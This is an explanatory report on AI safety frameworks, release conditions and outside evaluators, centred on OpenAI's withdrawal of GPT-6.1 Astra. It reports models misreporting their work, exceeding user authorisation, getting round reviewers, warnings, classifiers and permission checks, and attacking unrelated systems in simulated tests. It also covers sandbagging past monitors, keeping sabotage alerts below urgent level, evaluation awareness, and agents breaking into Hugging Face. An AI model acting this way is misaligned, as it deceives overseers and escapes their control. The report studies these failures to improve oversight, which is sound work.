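# Publishing AI developers' release conditions, and what outside evaluators are told before release

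## Safety plans, release conditions and outside evaluators

Before an AI company releases a new model to customers, it usually tests the model for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Most leading developers have published a plan, known as a safety framework, that sets out which dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its plan the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI. Several did so after sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such plans.

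The company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Outsiders who want to judge a release therefore depend heavily on how precisely the company has stated its requirements for release and how much it told the independent testers it invited.

### From a trained model to a release

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer's staff then test the model with exam-style questions, simulated computer systems to attack and long tasks to finish alone. They often test a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got around it. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that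 it is very hard to get results that apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

The developer next compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it must add safeguards or stop. This step requires judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of a model released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the next level, at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In February 2026, Anthropic had written that a different threshold, for automating AI research, was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective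 than we would like".

When a model is near or over a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. It can also restrict who gets access. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with strict blocks on biology and hacking, while vetted organisations get Mythos, with looser blocks.

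Around this time the developer may bring in outside evaluators, people or organisations it does not employ, to test the model before release. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outsiders various versions of the model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and used their findings in its launch decision. The order of these steps can vary, since a developer may repair the model and test it again after a bad result.

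OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained in April 2025 that an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Outside evaluators supply evidence for the release decision but have no vote in it.

Developers release a model with a system card, which describes their tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but length is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. NPR found that developers sometimes give few details about how they reached their results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which give arguments and evidence about how much risk its models pose as a group.

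### Thresholds and release conditions

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, which is not necessarily the point at which a company will refuse to release it. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify what OpenAI must do once a model meets it.

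A release condition is a requirement a model must meet before its developer lets outsiders use it. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to hold back very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This condition concerns the safeguards because the model has already crossed the capability threshold. The wording is vague enough that two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small, and OpenAI itself makes the final decision.

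METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine companies define capability thresholds and nine state conditions for halting a planned release, but the two groups are not identical. Magic, a developer of coding models, has thresholds but no such conditions, while the Korean company Naver has the conditions but no thresholds.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company gave it only to a small group of vetted customers. In April 2026, Anthropic had similarly decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's large jump in ability, and offered it to a limited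 set of partners for defensive security work. Developers can therefore set different conditions for different levels of release.

A condition may also concern behaviour. A model might be no better at hacking than its predecessor and still be unfit for release because it lies about its work or ignores limits that users set. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts as people intend, and that its new requirements slow down releases. It is harder to state how much of this evidence is enough than to list hacking feats.

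On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI did not conclude that the model had met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Acting on the possibility for more than three weeks was sensible for a danger of this kind, but it means that the published threshold alone would not have told an outsider when the safeguards would begin. Thresholds can also become outdated. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical levels.

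### Who the outside evaluators are

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate quoted by NPR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It also reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a research nonprofit, studies how AI systems behave and how well developers' own tests would catch bad behaviour. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models know enough biology to be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that do similar work.

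Governments fund their own institutes, but money is an awkward subject for other evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Some decline. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff apart from free use of models, and it has acknowledged that this, together with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. That seems the right thing to worry about, because even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for future access.

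Developers can withhold access from outside evaluators. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, though the two had worked together on earlier models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. If a developer can refuse a national government's testers, a small nonprofit has little leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

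### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, separates three things that a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from typing questions and reading answers to inspecting the model's inner workings and retraining it. Information covers the model's training data, its safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests.

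Developers may give evaluators extensive access but little information, or the reverse, and access without information can seriously mislead. Suppose an evaluator asks a new model fifty questions about growing a dangerous virus, and it gives useful answers to five. The model might know little virology, but it could also know the answers and have learned to refuse, or a classifier could be intercepting the questions before they reach it. The model might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly because it has detected a test. If the model knows the answers and the evaluator does not know that a classifier blocked the questions, the report might contain what Charnock and colleagues call a false negative, a dangerous ability that the test missed. An evaluator can also overestimate a model's ability, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory.

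The evaluator can check some of this. OpenAI let organisations testing GPT-5 for biological and hacking risks use it both with and without safeguards. It gave several others the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, where sandbagging may show. But an evaluator who can only send questions and read answers has little means of confirming a developer's statement that no classifier was active, or that the test questions were never in the training data. A statement that the evaluator relies on without having checked it is a developer assurance, and a conclusion that rests on one is no stronger than the assurance.

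Time is the easiest of the three to measure. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got only four, after it had already cut back its plans to fit five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also had less than a week each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In so little time, an evaluator can run its existing tests, but it can hardly design new ones for an unfamiliar model or find out whether a strange result came from the model or from a fault in the test.

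### Three audiences for a safety detail

A developer that discovers something about a model's dangers has to decide whom to tell: the public, a government, or an evaluator whose non-disclosure agreement bars it from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI treated these audiences differently in its August announcement about Astra. The public post included the definition of the Critical threshold and the company's conclusion that it could not rule out Astra reaching it, but no test scores. Government agencies and selected safety organisations were to test the model itself.

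Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two fair reasons for telling the public less. Some safety information would help malicious actors. For instance, a precise account of what a classifier fails to catch would show them how to get past it. Other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators much more than it publishes and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of checking the raw facts, which works only to the extent that the evaluator has seen what matters and is free to say so.

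How freely outside evaluators can publish depends on their contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with them. OpenAI treats unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement as confidential. It also reviews and approves evaluators' publications, checking for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. One excerpt lets evaluators publish results from the publicly available version of a model, but not from versions that OpenAI never made generally available. An evaluator who found something alarming in an early version that OpenAI changed before launch would need written permission to describe it.

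Redaction, the removal of confidential material from a report before publication, raises the same problem in a milder form, because readers can see that something is missing. When Anthropic published a redacted risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said that some external reviewers would see the full text and that it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives the public an indirect check on the company's choices.

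A company can give a government agency details that are too dangerous to publish, and the agency, unlike a nonprofit, is part of a state that can act on them. But a company may inform the government without informing the public, or the reverse.

### Use inside the company before release

Companies use their models long before releasing them to the public, the stage this report has focused on so far. OpenAI describes three stages: research, in which it trains and tests a model in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, in which its employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, in which outsiders can use it. A test just before external deployment can't prevent anything that happens in the first two stages.

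METR argued in January 2025 that an AI model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Crash-testing cars before sale makes sense, METR wrote, because a car mostly endangers people after it is sold, but laboratories that study dangerous pathogens need strict security from the start. Training is also hard to undo, because the weights remain, and can still be stolen, after a company withdraws a model from its customers. METR thought pre-release testing was probably necessary but insufficient by itself.

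An example of this worry came eighteen months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. But OpenAI's own conduct supports the argument. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest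 planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, was still on hold.

Internal use also produces evidence that no outside tester can get from the model alone. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An evaluator with a week of access and without those records would have been unlikely to see even one case.

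OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one of its three stages to the next. It also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

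## GPT-6.1 Astra and the arguments about publishing release conditions

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and was supposed to need less human help than GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of the month. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

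Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. NDTV Profit reported that it had improved on "model laziness", Jain's term for problems such as giving up when a task gets hard. The improvement and the failings may be connected, because a model that rarely gives up has more chances to push past a limit. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models that are too eager to finish and read their instructions too permissively. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

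In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Israel National News, Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, but the statement did not include a number for that bar. It is also unclear whether the model could still be released. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* described it as scrapped, and reported that OpenAI would look for the root cause and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that a later launch was still possible, which fits OpenAI's later description of the model as held back.

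Cancelling a flagship model the day before a product conference is expensive, so the cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI has a release standard and sometimes enforces it. But outsiders could not see what the standard was or how far short of it the model fell.

### What OpenAI had published beforehand

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had last revised in April 2025, was the obvious place to look for a rule. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. These do not include lying about work or exceeding permission, which are behaviours. The framework does treat a misaligned model as a danger inside the company, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called this a clear improvement. But it complained that the sections on safeguards generally do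 not state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European rules. It covers loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but the announcement gave no pass mark. On 1 September, OpenAI mentioned that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the July break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not disclose them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it, but does not explain what counts as a pass.

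The system card does contain scores for both kinds of failing. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI used as its comparison:

| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer that has refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
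| Attacks an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work, under the usual confirmation rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Does something a user would strongly object to, in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI's text gave the honesty results as ratios. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to admit that it had no working search tool about ten times as often.

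The card's alignment section does not state what score a model needed on any of these tests. Press accounts of the cancellation gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra either, and a cancelled model normally gets no system card. By late September, someone could have learned from these documents how the predecessor behaved, but not what result would stop its successor.

On 29 September OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. The company's statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, mainly compared its safety with that of earlier models. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, the model tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of tests, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol, released the week before, and 17.4% for "Astra", apparently GPT-6 Astra on an updated version of the test.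 OpenAI therefore can't have applied a flat limit of, say, 20% on this test to every model. It may hold its most capable models to stricter limits, which would make sense because they can do more damage. Or it may require each model to behave at least as well as its predecessor, a rule that GPT-6.1 Sol would have met and GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the autumn, makes that second guess harder to defend. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. The published evidence fits two explanations. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than lying about an action, and OpenAI may have treated it that way, or it may have relaxed its standard for honest reporting in the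 weeks after the cancellation.

### Arguments for publishing

A release condition is a kind of promise, and the simplest argument for publishing it is that outsiders can then check whether the developer kept it. Outside checks matter because a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, so its own opinion that the model is safe enough deserves some suspicion. Checking works only if the condition is definite enough to compare with evidence and outsiders can get that evidence.

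OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold comes close to meeting both. The company published the definition of its Critical level before it tested GPT-6 Astra, and then described the results. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. A security researcher can compare those results with the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems, and consider whether they meet it. METR has used a published OpenAI threshold in much the same way. Outsiders could not do this for GPT-6.1 Astra because they had neither the condition nor the results.

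Even for cybersecurity, though, outsiders could check only the claim that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They had to take OpenAI's word that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If publishing is meant to let people check promises, the release condition needs to be at least as precise as the capability threshold.

A published condition is also harder to loosen after the results are in. Test results tend to arrive when the pressure to launch is greatest, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed shortly before its planned release. Someone who sets the pass mark at that point can choose one that the model meets, perhaps without quite realizing it. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they collect the data for much the same reason. This argument depends only on people reasoning less well when they badly want a particular answer.

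Publishing release conditions has already helped outsiders spot one loosening at OpenAI. When the company revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Publication did not prevent the change, and a company can have good reasons to revise a rule after learning more. But because both versions were public, anyone could compare them and object to the change. If OpenAI relaxed its standard for honesty between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, no one outside the company could have noticed.

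Conditions also help people interpret test results. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise, writing malicious code for them and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Everything was simulated, and the model often suspected this, so the institute was unsure how the model would behave in a real network.

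The rate of 2 in 500 might reassure someone because it fell so far, or might seem too high to someone who thinks a model released to the general public should never do this when told not to. OpenAI said it was confident in the release because GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. That is a weak standard, since the older model tried to get round warnings 64% of the time. A fall to 19% is a great improvement, but the new model still ignored the spirit of a warning in about one test in five. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that the tests ran without its other safeguards, which makes 19% less alarming. It did not say what rate it would have found unacceptable in either case.

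Publication would also help other companies and regulators compare developers. In September 2026, executives at Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. A company that slows down needs a way to know whether its rivals are holding to a similar standard. Customers and governments also have reason to care if one developer releases models that misreport 1% of their actions while another allows no more than 0.1%.

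Publishing release conditions would not be enough to make companies comparable, because two companies can state the same number and measure different things. OpenAI warns in its system card that even its own scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because its tests and graders change. Its largest test of misbehaviour uses coding conversations from its own employees, which no other company has. Comparison would require shared tests, and probably an outsider to run them. Publishing the conditions would at least show where the definitions differ, which would help readers avoid ranking companies on figures that measure different things.

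### Arguments against publishing

One of Anthropic's reasons for telling the public less is that safety details help attackers, which is clearly true of some details. OpenAI monitors what its models do and gives each alert a priority, and the most urgent alerts page its security team. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes kept the alert below the most urgent level. Publishing exactly what triggers that level would make it easier to avoid.

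The best reply is to separate the condition from the method of enforcing it. Publishing a requirement that a model misreport fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its actions would not help a hacker. OpenAI already publishes figures that are arguably more useful to an attacker, such as the 91.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra refused in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It has also published clear operating rules. In August it said that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and on keeping to its instructions in users' work, and publishing a pass mark for either would have posed very little security risk.

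A second worry is commercial. Competitors could learn what a company is building from a condition written for a particular product. If the company also published its progress towards meeting the condition, rivals and investors would know when a launch was running late. Developers have a fair claim to keep that information private.

But a general condition can apply to every model without naming one, and a developer can wait to publish the results until it has decided whether to release the model. For GPT-6.1 Astra, newspapers already had the planned month of release, the products it was to join and the kinds of test it had failed. A score and a pass mark would have revealed little more about OpenAI's plans. They might have embarrassed the company just after it had acted responsibly, while less candid rivals avoided embarrassment. That is a good reason for all developers to publish on similar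 terms, rather than for all of them to stay silent.

The objection that I would take most seriously concerns what publication does to the conditions themselves.

A developer that publishes a strict release condition and then fails to meet it faces criticism and perhaps a lawsuit. A lax or vague condition carries little of this risk, so lawyers and managers will prefer wording that the company is sure to satisfy. Strict conditions may also discourage a company from testing for dangers, because a bad result would force it to act.

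"Sufficiently minimize" is the kind of wording to expect if this objection is right. The cancellation also gives the objection some support, because the standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet was unpublished. If OpenAI had been required to publish a figure months earlier, it might have chosen one that the model would have met.

Some evidence suggests that companies will look for dangerous abilities even when their release conditions are public. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity was public, and OpenAI still looked for the dangerous ability, found it and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It later acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, and thezvi gave the company credit for admitting it. In both cases, though, OpenAI was able to add safeguards and release the model. A company would probably be more tempted not to look if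 a bad result would end a launch altogether, and these cases cannot show how it would behave then.

Outside testing is the best remedy because evaluators can examine problems the developer would rather avoid. The UK AI Security Institute designed its hacking exercise for GPT-6 Astra after recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects. Private release conditions can be just as vague as public ones, and publishing them at least lets critics object to the vagueness.

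### Models that know the rules

If a developer publishes a condition, the model may also learn what result would block its release. Developers train models on text from the internet, which could include the developers' own safety plans. This would cause trouble only if the model recognised that it was being tested, cared about the outcome and could change its behaviour without being caught.

In early 2025, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, an arithmetic test and let it find a document saying that models that did extremely well would not be released. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test of its behaviour.

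Newer models often show awareness of being evaluated. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The model expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% at the high setting for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without being detected, even by monitors built to catch it. OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology tests, because OpenAI's scores slipped slightly while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two sets of tests may have measured different things.

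These findings are worrying for testing in general, but they are a weaker argument for secret pass marks. If a model has the goal of being released and detects that its honesty is being tested, it can behave perfectly for the whole test, whether the limit is 1% or 0.1%. An exact number would help it more in a test of ability, where it could aim for a score just under the threshold, but developers already publish thresholds for ability. Keeping the test questions and scenarios secret, and making them hard to distinguish from ordinary work, would do more good than hiding the number.

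GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests even though any capable model could guess that developers dislike deception. If it was trying to pass, it lacked the skill to do so, which is mildly reassuring about this model. The result is no evidence about models that are better at deception, because they would have passed.

### Thin evidence and false precision

Nobody knows how many false reports per thousand actions would lead to a serious accident. Any limit is therefore partly a guess, and stating it to a decimal place can make it look like a measurement of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, acknowledged in a 2025 brief that thresholds are difficult to set while the science is so new.

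The reply is that OpenAI had to approve or reject the release of GPT-6.1 Astra based on whatever evidence it had, and keeping a limit private does not make it better founded. Publishing the limit and the reasons for it would let others point out a bad guess.

But the number has to come with a description of the test. In OpenAI's own tests of simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful or unauthorised outcomes in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it the confirmation policy that users get by default, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The model would have failed a 10% limit in the first set-up and met it in the second.

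The seriousness of the behaviour matters just as much. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for mild misbehaviour, such as overstating its confidence, in 13.62% of them, and for more serious behaviour in 0.063%. The model could therefore pass or fail a rule of "less than 1% misbehaviour", depending on what counts.

Even a well-defined condition can leave the release decision open. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it misreports fewer than 1% of its actions. A tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen actions and finds that the model misreported 6. The estimated rate is 0.6%, so the model seems to pass.

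The tester has seen only a sample, however, and another 1,000 actions might have contained 3 false reports or 10. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. Here the interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. The model passes if the rule is that the estimate must be below 1%, but fails if the whole interval must be below 1%. The developer and a critic could therefore agree on the facts and quote the same published condition, but disagree about whether the model met it.

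With 1,000 actions, the lenient rule allows up to 9 false reports and the strict rule allows up to 3. Either rule can give the wrong result. A model whose true rate of misreporting is 1.2% should fail, but it has about a one in four chance of passing under the lenient rule. If the developer tests four slightly different versions, all equally bad, and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes rises to about two in three. A published condition therefore also needs to state how many attempts are allowed.

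The strict rule, by contrast, can fail a model that meets the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.6%, comfortably within the limit, would fail about 85% of the time in a test of 1,000 actions. A larger test would make this less likely. If the tester checked 10,000 actions and found 60 false reports, the estimate would still be 0.6%, but the interval would narrow to between about 0.5% and 0.8%, and the model would pass under both rules. However, someone has to check all those actions, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

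## The Seoul commitments and the plans companies published

AI companies first promised as a group to set limits of this kind in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. In the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalties for breaking them and nobody responsible for checking whether companies keep them.

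### What the companies promised

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from one of its models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It was to consult trusted outsiders about them, including its home government where appropriate, to explain how it chose them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

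The companies also promised to set out what they would do if a model's risks reached a threshold. They would continue developing or deploying it only if they judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards could do that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

Companies were to publish all of this, but a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the disproportionality condition applies only to commercial information or also to information that would increase risk, but in either case the company itself makes the judgment.

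A company that uses the exception must still share the details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The text does not define "trusted actors", which could include outside evaluators. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves none of them could meet this commitment by saying so.

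Companies may revise their approach as the science develops, provided that they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

### Who signed and who published

The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

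In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. GovAI later counted twelve as well. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of these documents, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

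Eight of the twenty companies failed to publish a plan, which is discouraging because publication is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. Some of those that did publish left out things they had promised. METR found conditions for halting a model's development, as opposed to its release, in eight of the twelve frameworks. The other four frameworks came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all signed in Seoul.

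### Five thresholds for biological weapons

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set risk thresholds, but most published capability thresholds instead. The commitments allow this, and a model's capabilities are easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. But these companies must still state how much risk may remain once their safeguards are in place, and few have done so precisely.

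The table compares five companies' thresholds for help with biological weapons, with one threshold from each company. The wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta is as METR quoted it in December 2025. "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives someone, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What the model does | Compared with what |
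|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain, and use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
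| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Gives uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a STEM education | Gives "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
| Meta, first threat scenario | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Lets them "succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows" | Whether the model "uniquely" makes the scenario possible |

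The five companies worry about much the same thing, but their labels do not match. A biology graduate would presumably count as a novice under OpenAI's plan and a medium-skilled actor under Microsoft's. Microsoft's top level, Critical, is partly for models that greatly lower the barriers for low-skilled people. OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. If two companies each rated a model "High", a reader would learn little about which model was more dangerous.

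None of the definitions gives a number. Researchers can measure uplift by asking two groups of novices to do the same laboratory work, giving the model to only one group, and comparing the results. The result depends on which tools the other group may use. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 with a chatbot from 2023, and 15 in 100 with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools and raises it by half compared with the 2023 chatbot. A company that has specified the comparison, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have, still has to decide whether tripling a small success rate is "meaningful" or "severe".

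Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

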